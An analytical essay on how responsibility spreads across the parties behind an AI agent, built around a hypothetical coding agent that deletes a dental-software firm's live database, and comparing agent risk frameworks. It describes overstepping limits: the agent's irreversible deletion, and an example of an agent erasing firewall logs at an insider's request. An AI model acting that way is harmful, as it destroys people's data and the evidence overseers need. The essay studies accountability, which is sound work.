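# Diffusion of responsibility across chains of AI agents, tools and deployers

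## The parties behind an agent's action and what it means to be responsible

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, usually through tools, with limited human direction. One organisation rarely builds and runs an agent alone. One company trains the model, another writes the software that turns it into a product, others run the services the agent calls, and a customer deploys it. When the agent causes harm, each of them can say, often truthfully, that the harm depended on what someone else did. Diffusion of responsibility, in its broad sense, is the spreading of responsibility over so many parties that each bears, or feels, little of it. The practical problem for the people harmed is finding out who must answer to them, and for what.

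### A deleted database

In a hypothetical case, a twelve-person firm sells appointment software to dental clinics. One of its programmers tells a coding agent to tidy up the firm's test system, where staff try out changes. The agent lists every database its access key can reach, classifies one with an uninformative name as a leftover from testing, and sends a delete command through the interface of the firm's data host. That database is the live one, so the clinics lose their appointment books. The newest copy the firm holds elsewhere is five weeks old.

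Nobody intended this, but five parties had made choices that allowed it.

| Party | Who that is in general | In the case | What they had decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The organisation that trains the underlying model | An AI company | To release the model for general coding work, after training that favoured finishing a task over stopping to ask |
| Scaffold builder | Whoever makes the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and permission checks | The seller of the coding assistant | To require human approval for deletions by default, and to let customers switch that off |
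| Tool provider | Whoever runs or maintains a service or program that the agent calls | The hosting company | To issue keys that cover every database in an account, and to run delete commands at once, with no confirmation step |
| Deployer | The organisation or person that puts an agent to work and grants it access | The dental-software firm, through its owner | To switch the approvals off because they slowed the work, and to leave the key in a project file |
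| User | The person who gives the agent its task | The programmer | To ask for a tidy-up without naming the databases, and not to watch the run |

These are roles, and one party can fill several. A freelancer who installs an agent and gives it tasks is both deployer and user, and a model developer may sell its own scaffold. (EU law gives "deployer" a definition of its own.)

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In this case it is the firm, since the programmer was doing the firm's work. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants of authority from a person to an agent and on to its sub-agents and tools. A sub-agent is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent. Here, the firm authorised the programmer, the programmer instructed the agent, and the key gave the agent power over the hosting account. The model developer and the scaffold builder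 are outside the chain because they granted no authority over the clinics' data, but their choices affected how the agent used its authority.

### Five senses of "responsible"

People may give different answers about who was responsible for the deletion and all be right, because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart that separates causal, role, liability and moral responsibility. Five senses matter for an agent's action: having caused something, deserving blame for it, owing an explanation, owing compensation, and having had a duty to prevent it.

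Causing an outcome is the least demanding sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be a cause, though not necessarily the sole or most important one. They use a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the database case, one such set contains the model's training, the option to switch approvals off, the owner's use of that option, the wide key, the missing confirmation step and the loosely worded request. If any one of these were missing, the rest would not suffice, so all five parties caused the deletion. The agent also caused it, and on Porter and colleagues' account this is the only sense in which an AI system can be responsible. AI systems are not legal persons, and most philosophers who write on the subject hold that they lack something that moral agency requires,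 such as consciousness or an understanding of reasons.

According to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, people deserve blame for a harm only if they caused it by acting faultily. The programmer caused the loss but had no idea that the key gave access to the live data, and tidying a test system is a normal request. The owner is more blameworthy because she switched off the check that would have caught the error. Whether the hosting company was at fault depends on what a careful host would do. Porter and colleagues warn against holding the nearest human, typically the person supervising the machine, responsible for everything, because this makes that person a scapegoat and lets others bear less responsibility than they should.

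Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge and sanction it. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a regulator, a professional body or a journalist. An actor can owe an explanation without deserving blame. The firm's owner must explain the loss to the clinics even if an inquiry later clears her, and the firm will in turn want an explanation from the seller of the coding assistant. None of this can start until someone has traced the act. Attributability means that an agent's action can be traced to a particular agent, and from it to a person or organisation. (Some moral philosophers use the same word for a person's authorship of an act.) Identity binding means linking an agent or its actions to a verified person or organisation. Failure attribution means finding which component, agent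 or step in a run caused the failure.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it. It often follows blame but can arise without it. Under strict liability, a party must pay for certain kinds of harm even if no one proves it was at fault. If the firm promised the clinics in its contracts that their records would be safe, it owes them money even if the hosting company's design was the real mistake.

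The duty to prevent harm comes from a role, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Suppose the programmer also looked after backups and had asked for a second storage account, but the owner refused. The programmer then had the duty to keep the data safe, although the owner bears most of the blame for the missing copies. In Porter and colleagues' analysis, a role is a condition of liability and moral accountability but does not by itself create either. A duty can also be missing. If nobody at the firm or the hosting company was assigned to check that a testing key could not reach live data, one can list every cause of the deletion and still find no one who failed to do an assigned task.

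### Many hands

The many-hands problem is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. In its classic statement, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He rejected the two usual responses. The hierarchical response assigns responsibility to whoever holds the highest office, and the collective response assigns it to the organisation as a whole. Thompson (2017) explained in *Designing Responsibility* that under the collective response either all members are equally to blame or none is, whatever each of them did.

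Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it, and insofar as they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is common in organisations, and often true, because staff can replace one another. Thompson answers that if this excused one person it would excuse each of the others, and no one would be responsible. Ignorance excuses a person only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake can still be responsible for it if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, the owner of the dental-software firm cannot plead that she never imagined this deletion if she should have known that unattended agents with wide access sometimes delete the wrong thing.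 "I had no choice" usually means that the speaker did not choose the range of options. The owner might say that a firm of her size has to use coding agents to survive, but she still chose how to use them.

These criteria allow comparisons. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, holds that one official can be more responsible than another, though it does not follow, as it does in law, that each owes a proportionate share of compensation. But the criteria have limits, and Thompson concedes that after a great disaster the faults of all the individuals, added together, may still look small beside the harm. He therefore proposes that organisations name particular people to watch over their structure and correct its defects, so that after the next failure everyone knows whom to blame. He admits that this involves still more people, though with more precisely defined duties.

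That remedy fits agents less well than it fits a ministry, whose head can appoint an overseer. The AI company, the seller of the coding assistant, the hosting company and the dental-software firm have no common superior with the authority to appoint one. They are linked only by contracts, and some of them have no contract with one another.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and named three other barriers to accountability: "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She worried that there would be more and more harms that nobody would answer for, sometimes out of real puzzlement and sometimes out of evasion. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) re-examines the four barriers for machine learning, where software's behaviour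 comes from training on data and not only from rules a programmer wrote.

Nissenbaum found the problem of many hands at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person deciding everything; separate teams and outside suppliers write its modules; finished systems depend on other systems; and the fault may lie in the hardware rather than the code. Cooper and colleagues add the machine-learning pipeline, in which different people may frame the problem, select the data, choose a type of model, train and compare versions, and monitor the result after release. Builders also start from models that someone else has trained, and those models are also the work of many people. If a pre-trained model causes harm in a specialized use, its makers may have said too little about its limits, or the builders who adopted it may have used it beyond those limits. The database case raises much the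 same question about the model developer and the scaffold builder. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability when developers present errors as a natural hazard of programming. Society then treats the damage, in Nissenbaum's words, as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Machine learning makes this excuse more believable because a statistical method will always make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its makers can describe each missed tumour as an expected error. If accuracy falls well below 94 per cent after release, they can blame a bug, though the cause may be negligence or a model that performs poorly on new patients.

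When people use the computer as a scapegoat for an error, they stop looking for the humans behind it. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues find new versions in talk of "intelligent" systems and "accountable algorithms", and in appeals to chance, since training involves random choices and a developer can attribute a harmful output to randomness. They also describe how a developer can switch between excuses for a wrong decision, pointing to the system's overall error rate or calling the decision a bug, depending on which excuse is easier to defend. After the deletion, a coding assistant's seller can use either excuse, and can add that the agent "went rogue".

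Ownership without liability describes an industry whose companies hold strong property rights in their products but use licences and terms of service to disclaim liability for the harm those products cause. Cooper and colleagues report that suppliers of algorithmic systems cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. They also describe a human version of the scapegoat, in which a manufacturer blames the user for misusing the product, as happened in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The seller of the coding assistant could likewise blame customers by citing a clause that requires them to review every command.

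Cooper and colleagues argue from concepts and illustrations and do not measure how often each barrier lets someone escape responsibility. Most of their examples are classifiers, which sort cases or make predictions, and in many of those uses a person can still decide whether to act on the result. An agent's output can itself be the harmful act. In the database case, nobody checked the model's mistake before it affected the clinics' records, because the owner had removed the one step at which a person would have reviewed it.

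### Many hands, responsibility gap and diffusion

Writers often confuse the many-hands problem with two other ideas, which matters because the remedies differ. In a many-hands case, there may well be people to blame, but the candidates are too many. An investigator of the deletion finds that five parties contributed and must work out how much each should answer for.

A responsibility gap is said to arise when no person can fairly be held responsible for something an autonomous machine did. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. The rule depends on control, which the manufacturer passes to the operator through a manual explaining what the machine will do. It fails when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias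 imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own program in response to the building's traffic. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to assume responsibility for them. A gap would arise in the database case only if all five parties had taken proper care and the agent had still done something that none of them could have foreseen or prevented. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps exist.

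Diffusion of responsibility, in the narrower sense psychologists use, concerns how people act before harm occurs. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) used the idea to explain why a witness who believes others are present is less likely to summon help. The onlookers share the responsibility for stepping in, so none of them feels it is theirs alone. Something similar can happen in the database case. The hosting company may leave out a confirmation step because it expects the coding assistant to ask, while the owner switches off the assistant's prompts because she expects the host to keep copies. Each relies on a safeguard that the other has not provided. This diffusion would have happened even if an investigator could later establish exactly what both of them did and who was to blame.

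A governance gap is a missing or unenforceable rule or duty, or missing evidence, and is distinct from any harm that results. If no law or contract required the hosting company to confirm deletions, or if nobody kept a log of the agent's commands, that gap existed before the programmer typed the request and would have existed even if the agent had deleted the right database.

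## How agent risk frameworks classify the problem

A risk framework lists what can go wrong with a technology and, in most cases, what organisations should do about it. Anyone who writes one for AI agents has to decide how to classify the missing duties and missing evidence in the database case. They can list unclear accountability as a separate risk, make clear accountability a duty for organisations, or mention unclear accountability as a background condition that makes other harms more likely. The choice matters because security teams and auditors tend to work through these lists entry by entry.

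### Two starting points from 2023

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) tried to anticipate harms before companies had deployed many agents. It treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the less its designers specify how it should reach a goal, the more it affects the world without a person in between, the more it behaves as though it had a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans.

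"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" sorts the harms into three categories. Systemic and delayed harms build up from many small decisions, such as those of a rent-setting algorithm that may have pushed up housing costs across the United States. Collective disempowerment means that people lose the ability to decide together how to govern their communities, either because decisions pass to machines or because the companies that control the machines gain too much power. The third category is harms yet to be identified, which may come from behaviour that designers did not foresee. For example, one game-playing system steered in endless circles because that scored more points than finishing the race.

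Chan and colleagues discuss eroded accountability as part of how power could pass gradually from humans to machines, as separate groups hand over one function after another, rather than as its own category. They cite Nissenbaum, and Cooper and colleagues, on how weak accountability lets organisations push the harms of algorithms onto others. They add that the risk of collective disempowerment may not be large enough to concern any single party. Each organisation gains from delegating its own decisions, but everyone bears the loss of control.

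Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent does not move responsibility onto it. Companies, developers and regulators stay responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone who then causes harm. They also want attention to economic incentives and company culture, so the remedies they discuss include audits, standard documentation for data and models, a ban on highly agentic systems in sectors such as health care and finance, and a regulator that approves algorithms before release. None of these would trace one agent's action to one party. Tracing would not help much with harms like the rent increases anyway, because no single decision caused them.

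OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for tracing harms to the people behind them. It recommends attributability, among other practices, as a deterrent. Where nobody can prevent a harm in advance, people may still hold back if they expect others to trace it to them. Shavit and colleagues therefore propose giving each running agent a unique identifier that leads to the person it acts for. They also hold that at least one human party should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

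The framework's three main parties are the model developer, the system deployer and the user. Tool providers are not among them. The system deployer builds and runs the software around the model, so this role covers both the scaffold builder and the deployer in the database case. Attributability in this form mostly helps identify the user, which suits the case of a criminal who uses an agent to defraud people. It would help less in the dental clinics case, where nobody doubts who typed the request and the dispute is about what four other parties had decided.

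### Untraceable actions as a security threat

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of software weaknesses many security teams use, treats the problem as one of evidence. Its *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) includes a threat called repudiation and untraceability. Repudiation means that someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise. The threat arises when an agent's logs are too sparse, or its decisions too opaque, for anyone to establish what it did and why. The remedy is a full set of cryptographically signed logs, so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. In the database case, the hosting company's records would show that a delete command was sent with a valid key, but without fuller logs they would not show whether the agent, the programmer or a thief with a copy of the key sent it.

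OWASP's later *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* has no heading for repudiation. Its headings are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Repudiation may have been left out because all ten describe ways for something to go wrong, whereas repudiation is an inability to prove afterwards what went wrong. The document still includes logging as a defence against other threats. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) compared their audit firm's taxonomy with 18 other frameworks. They found that nothing in OWASP's top ten corresponded to any entry in their governance category, which includes accountability.

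Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) has an entry for insufficient transparency and accountability, which covers decisions that an organisation cannot later explain because the agent left no adequate record. Microsoft classes this as an existing failure of AI systems rather than one new to agents. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem between two groups of risks. Legal accountability, meaning the difficulty of determining who is responsible for a model without good documentation, is in a non-technical group, while actions that nobody can explain or trace are in a group on agents. The atlas thereby separates what happened from who is responsible for it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match only three of 18 frameworks closely to both their governance category and their category for agents, and the atlas is one of them.

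### Accountability beside four other risks

Government security agencies have gone furthest in treating accountability as a separate risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May 2026, it listed "accountability gaps", privilege escalation and emergent behaviours among the new risks that agents introduce.

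The agencies describe five kinds of risk. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices at set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions only once. Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in ways its makers did not intend. Structural risks arise when agents and tools are so tightly connected that one error spreads. Accountability risks arise because the architecture of these systems can hide what caused an action.

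The agencies give several reasons for this. An agent may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents or pass work down a long delegation chain without its operators seeing it. The same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce a failure. Logs are often huge, repetitive and loosely structured. Tools may work outside the area that an organisation monitors, and the organisation then struggles to account for what they did. The agencies also put factual errors under this heading, because an agent with access to reliable documents may still answer from its internal knowledge without saying so, and a reader then cannot tell where a false statement came from.

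In one example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third executes, each with a limited task. Fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to determine which component or design choice caused the error. The organisation then cannot easily explain the outcome, assign responsibility or show that it complied with its obligations.

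This resembles the many-hands problem, except that the "hands" are components of one system. Attributing a failure to a component would only begin to settle which organisation should answer for it. If investigators learn that the planning agent misread an invoice, they still have to ask whether the model developer, the scaffold builder or the deployer should have prevented the error.

Accountability also fails in the examples that the agencies give for other risks. Under privilege risks, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because they record every action under the trusted agent's identity. More logging would not help, since the logs are complete but point to the wrong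 party. Under behaviour risks, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them, destroying evidence that an inquiry would need.

The agencies want developers to turn on full logging by default, keep one audit log for all exchanges between agents, and have agents show where key parts of a response came from. They ask vendors and operators to run agents in environments where the agents cannot write to the logs, and to require human approval for any request to delete an audit record. They also say agents should be able to delegate tasks without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and leaves a record.

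The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give little guidance on who is responsible for what. They recommend that vendors and operators define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and clearly assign responsibility for errors that the system causes. They do not suggest how a vendor and an operator should divide that responsibility or what happens if their policies conflict, so both could follow the advice while each assigns responsibility to the other.

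The guidance treats tool providers mainly as sources of components that others must check. The agencies advise organisations to verify that outside components come from trusted sources, keep a register of them, restrict agents to an approved list of tools, and log how agents use them. In the database case, the seller of the coding assistant and the dental-software firm would have had many of these checks to carry out. The agencies say that deleting critical records needs human approval, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They do not ask a hosting company to confirm a delete command that arrives through its interface, or to stop issuing keys that cover a whole account.

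### Duties in Singapore's framework and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital sector, treats responsibility as a duty rather than a risk to look for, and an organisation can breach a duty before any problem appears. IMDA issued its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The January version has four parts, in which IMDA asks organisations to assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly. Under accountability, it asks organisations to allocate responsibilities among their own staff and with outside suppliers.

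Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, quote two further demands in IMDA's framework. Organisations should extend identity management to agents, partly to "establish who holds accountability for each agent". They should also require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and actions that cross limits set by users. Deleting a live database is both high-stakes and irreversible. Under this approach, the dental-software firm was failing in its duty from the day the owner switched approvals off.

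The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of major AI companies. It came out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026 and was published in July. The companion report on agents pairs ten hazards with ten principles. One hazard is that agents take consequential actions that nobody can trace, so it is unclear which agent acted or on whose authority. Under the matching principle, traceable identity, each agent has a verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials with a limited scope and duration. These let others check whom they are dealing with and attribute actions afterwards, and they help people intervene when an agent malfunctions. A separate principle, auditability, addresses the hazard that nobody recorded what the agent did.

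Bengio and colleagues divide the work in more detail than most other frameworks do. Their "agent developer" corresponds to the scaffold builder in the database case.

| Party | Work under traceable identity | Work under auditability |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supply verifiable information about the model's origin and capabilities, and signal changes that call for a new check | None listed |
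| Agent developer | Build the system that issues credentials, and let agents carry proof of who authorised them and for what | Build logs of inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and a way for users to inspect them |
| Deployer | Set identity policies for its own use of the agent, and manage credentials until they expire | Configure the logs, protect them from tampering, and use them for alerts and incident response |
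| Cloud platform | Provide a secure environment outside which an agent's credentials do not work | None listed |

The model developer must only tell others what its model is and when it has changed, and is assigned no part in recording what agents built on the model do. Most of the tracing falls to the scaffold builder and the deployer, who are closer to the agents' actions. In the dental clinics' case, this division would at least have settled who should have kept the log of the agent's commands.

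Responsibility is less clear where parties share a duty. Some agents keep running after the session in which a user authorised them ends. Bengio and colleagues write that organisations then need clear policies on whether the credentials expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation, but they do not say which organisation should write the policy. Where several agents work together across companies, Bengio and colleagues make the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the logs coherent. But two companies' agents may deal with each other directly, with no such operator.

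The tool provider has no row in the table because Bengio and colleagues give it no separate tasks under either principle. Under a different principle, on resisting attacks, they ask deployers to test the security of the tools they connect. Their conclusion lists the tool supply chain as an open problem, including tool descriptions and remote services run by others. They acknowledge that current practice leaves configuration errors and risky connectors partly unaddressed. They also describe methods for attributing responsibility in insurance and liability as still at an early stage.

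The agreement Bengio and colleagues find across countries and companies is weaker evidence than it may seem. They drew their list of hazards partly from the six agencies' guidance and OWASP's top ten, so these documents do not independently confirm one another. Much of the evidence about what companies do in practice comes from what AI and cloud companies publish about their own products. This shows that several companies offer agent identities and logs, but not that customers use them or that anyone has resolved a dispute with them. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

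### Accountability as a matter for the organisation

Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems for clients and regulators, separates accountability from agent behaviour in its risk taxonomy, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe. Version 3.0 (July 2026) has 10 categories and 70 specific risks. The agent category covers autonomous actions, tool use and the integrity of multi-agent systems. Accountability is in the governance category, with documentation and compliance, and covers responsibilities, decision rights and redress for people whom a system has harmed.

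The placement is consistent with the firm's rule for dividing risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues split a risk in two if assessing it takes two different methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. An auditor can test whether an agent misuses a tool by giving it tasks and watching, but has to examine the organisation to find out who had the authority to switch off the agent's approvals. The drawback is that someone who reads only the category for agents will not find the question of who is responsible for them.

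Galdon Clavell and colleagues also claim that governance is the main failure in real incidents. In their example, systems discriminate because no process required anyone to test for fairness before release, not because bias is impossible to fix. They base this on their own audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, but do not report how often each cause occurred. Most of the systems they list are risk scores, chatbots and image classifiers, and they describe their agentic cases as emerging. The claim may well hold for agents, but their evidence is mainly about other kinds of AI.

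They also argue that many risk lists mix up harms, the ways harms surface, and root causes. A list may put "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity", although an auditor would measure the outcomes, look for the bias and recommend a change in the team. Lists of agent risks do something similar when they put accountability alongside privilege risks. In the agencies' procurement example, excessive access is a cause of the loss, and the misleading log is a reason nobody could quickly find out who caused it.

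Specialists in identity management start from the accounts that agents use. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) propose a governance taxonomy for machine identities, which are the keys, tokens and service accounts that software uses to access other systems. They identify accountability attribution both as one of several structural gaps in current practice and as one of the six domains that an organisation should govern.

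When an agent causes harm, they write, accountability spreads across its developers, the organisation that deployed it, the instruction that triggered the behaviour, and the access permissions that made the harm possible. The instruction and the permissions each trace back to a person or organisation, usually the user and the deployer. They cite Shavit and colleagues' proposal for unique agent identifiers and note that no standard system exists. They also describe a model that records every delegation from one agent to another as a relationship that others can verify cryptographically.

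Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that the outcomes of ordinary software can be traced to a human decision because a human defined the procedure the program carried out. An agent instead receives a goal, chooses its own steps and may create sub-agents, so no human approved the specific action that did the harm. An audit trail records what the agent did but may not show why. They conclude that structures built around named approvers are fundamentally unsound for agents.

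The database case supports only part of this. Nobody approved the deletion because the owner had switched approvals off, but that was a human decision that an inquiry could find and judge. Kurtz and Krawiecka also exaggerate the contrast with the past when they call attribution straightforward for harm by a human employee. Thompson wrote about many hands because attribution was not straightforward in government departments, even with no computers making decisions. Kurtz and Krawiecka's strongest point is about outcomes that nobody's decision fully determined. This comes close to Matthias's responsibility gap, but people can control a risk without having chosen the particular outcome.

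Their figures are more useful for showing how often organisations lack the basic means of tracing. In a survey they cite of more than 900 executives and technical staff, 45.6 per cent still relied on shared keys for authentication between agents, and only 22 per cent of teams treated agents as independent entities with their own identities. If several agents use one key, a log of that key's activity cannot show which of them acted. Kurtz and Krawiecka also present the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which caused losses of $5.4 to $10 billion, as the work of an ungoverned automated agent. The cause was an automated software update, which does not pursue a goal as an AI agent does, so the case is weak evidence of how responsibility spreads when an AI agent acts.

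### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Date | Where it places the problem | Parties it names | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 2023 | Background cause, within collective disempowerment | Companies, developers, regulators | Audits, documentation, limits on deployment |
| OpenAI's *Practices* | 2023 | A practice: attributability | Model developer, system deployer, user | A unique identifier for each agent |
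| OWASP's threat list | 2025 | Named threat: repudiation and untraceability | Developers and security teams | Signed logs that nobody can alter unnoticed |
| OWASP's top ten | For 2026 | No heading of its own | Developers and security teams | Logging as a defence against other threats |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | 2025 | Named failure mode, not new to agents | Builders and operators of agents | Adequate records of decisions |
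| IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* | 2025 | Two risks: legal accountability and untraceable actions | Organisations that govern AI | Documentation and governance processes |
| IMDA's framework | January 2026, revised May | Duty on organisations | Deploying organisations, their staff and suppliers | Named responsibility, agent identities, approval points |
| Kurtz and Krawiecka | April 2026 | Structural gap and domain of governance | Developers, deploying organisation | Verifiable records of delegation |
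| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | May 2026 | One of five named risks | Developers, vendors, operators | Unified logs, risk ownership in policies |
| Bengio and colleagues | July 2026 | Principles: traceable identity and auditability | Model developers, agent developers, deployers, cloud platforms | Verifiable credentials, protected logs |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | July 2026 | Part of governance, outside the category for agents | The organisation under audit | Audit of responsibilities, decision rights and redress |

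How a framework classifies the problem depends more on its writers' line of work than on its date. Security specialists mostly name a threat or a failure, since their readers defend systems. Public bodies and industry groups that write rules of conduct name a duty or a principle, and auditors look for something they can inspect in an organisation. OpenAI already treated attributability as a practice in 2023, so the field has not simply moved from naming the problem to assigning duties. Since then, frameworks have given tasks to more parties and described those tasks in more detail.

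The remedies are more alike than the classifications. Most of the frameworks from 2025 and 2026 recommend some combination of agent identities, logs and named owners, whether they classify the problem as a threat, a gap or a duty. These measures help to establish what happened, but accountability in Bovens's sense also needs a forum, which the frameworks barely cover. Galdon Clavell and colleagues include redress for people whom a system has harmed, and IBM lists legal accountability as a risk. Most of the other measures would help an organisation investigate its own agents, which is useful to the dental-software firm but of no direct use to a clinic that wants to know whom it can hold to account.

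These frameworks most consistently omit the tool provider. It is not among OpenAI's three main parties or in Kurtz and Krawiecka's account of where accountability spreads, although they cover supply chain integrity in a separate domain. The six agencies treat outside tools as components for others to verify, and Bengio and colleagues leave the tool supply chain as an open problem. IMDA's framework can reach tool providers through a deploying organisation's agreements with its suppliers, but this gives a small firm only as much protection as it can negotiate. In the database case, these frameworks would assign many tasks to the dental-software firm and the seller of the coding assistant, and almost none to the hosting company.

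## How control and knowledge are divided along the chain

A party can carry out the tasks a framework gives it only if it controls the relevant part of the system and knows enough to use that control well. In the database case, each of the five parties controlled something that could have prevented the deletion, but the information needed to spot the mistake was divided among them.

### Inside one run

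An agent works in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a text containing its instructions, the task and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, which may propose a tool call. The scaffold makes or blocks the call, the tool carries out or rejects the command, and the scaffold adds the result to the text and sends it to the model again. The model keeps no memory between exchanges, so it works only with what the scaffold includes each time.

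The model developer exercises its control before the loop begins. Training determines how the model tends to handle a vague instruction, whether it stops to ask, and which requests it refuses. The AI company made these choices before the dental-software firm bought the coding assistant. Refusals would have helped little here, because deleting an abandoned test database is a legitimate job. If the model ran on the AI company's servers, the company received every text the scaffold sent and every reply, including the proposed delete command. Those texts listed the database names but didn't show which one the clinics used. A developer that publishes its model for others to run on their own machines receives none of this text.

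The scaffold builder writes the standing instructions, decides what the agent carries over from one step to the next, chooses which tools it can call and sets when it must wait for a person. The seller of the coding assistant may also hold the fullest record of the run, if its product reports back, including the reason the model gave for treating one database as a leftover. But the seller cannot inspect the AI company's training, and a new version of the model may behave differently with the same instructions. The seller also did not know what the firm kept in each database.

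The hosting company decided what a call could do, how much access one key gave and whether a customer could undo a deletion. If it had kept deleted databases for a week, the clinics might have lost a morning's work instead of their appointment books. Unlike the coding assistant, the host also had the information that the clinics' software connected to this database all day. But customers sometimes delete live databases on purpose, and the host could not know that the sender had mistaken this one for a leftover.

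The owner chose where to keep the key and whether the agent needed approval, but she could not limit what the key gave access to, because the host issued only keys for the whole account. She knew that the clinics depended on the live database, but had no practical way to find out how often the model misjudges a database with an uninformative name. The programmer chose the wording of the task and could have watched the run, but did not know how much the key gave access to.

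| Party | What it controls | What it can see of the run | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's tendencies and refusals | The texts sent to the model and its replies, if the model runs on the developer's servers | Anything the scaffold leaves out, such as which database the clinics use |
| Scaffold builder | Instructions, memory, available tools, permission checks | Each step and the model's stated reason for it, if the product reports back | How the developer trained the model; which database matters to the customer |
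| Tool provider | What a call can do, how much a key covers, whether a customer can undo a deletion | The key, the command and the traffic to each database | The programmer's request, the reason for the command, whether a person approved it |
| Deployer | Credentials, approval settings, supervision, backups | Whatever the assistant and the host display, if anyone looks | The model's training and the host's internal design |
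| User | The wording of the task, and whether to watch | The agent's messages on the screen | How far the key reaches, unless someone has explained it |

Anyone who compared the assistant's log with the host's would have noticed the mistake. The first recorded the agent's reason for the deletion, and the second recorded the traffic to the database. Only the dental-software firm had accounts with both companies, so only someone there could easily have compared the logs, and with approvals off, nothing prompted anyone to do so.

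### Responsibility for what a party accepts

One response to this division is to hold each party responsible for whatever it chose to accept from the others. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues for this using Promise Theory, his method of modelling systems whose parts act independently. Its basic rule is that no party can promise anything on behalf of another. A supplier can only make an offer, and the "downstream" receiver decides whether to use it, so the receiver is responsible for that use.

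In Burgess's account of the loop, the model's provider need not respond to a prompt, the scaffold need not act on the model's reply, and a tool need not allow the call. Each is responsible for what it accepts, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility. Terms and conditions also pass the risk of using a tool to its user, so the provider is answerable mainly for serious bugs. In the database case, the dental-software firm therefore has most of the responsibility. The hosting company could have refused the delete command, so it was responsible for allowing the deletion, but its terms would probably pass much of that responsibility back to the firm.

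The argument is convincing about the approvals, which the owner knowingly switched off. It is weaker where the receiver cannot judge what it is accepting. A twelve-person firm cannot test a model's judgment across thousands of database names, so its ignorance may excuse it under Thompson's criteria. Relying on terms and conditions also recreates Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability.

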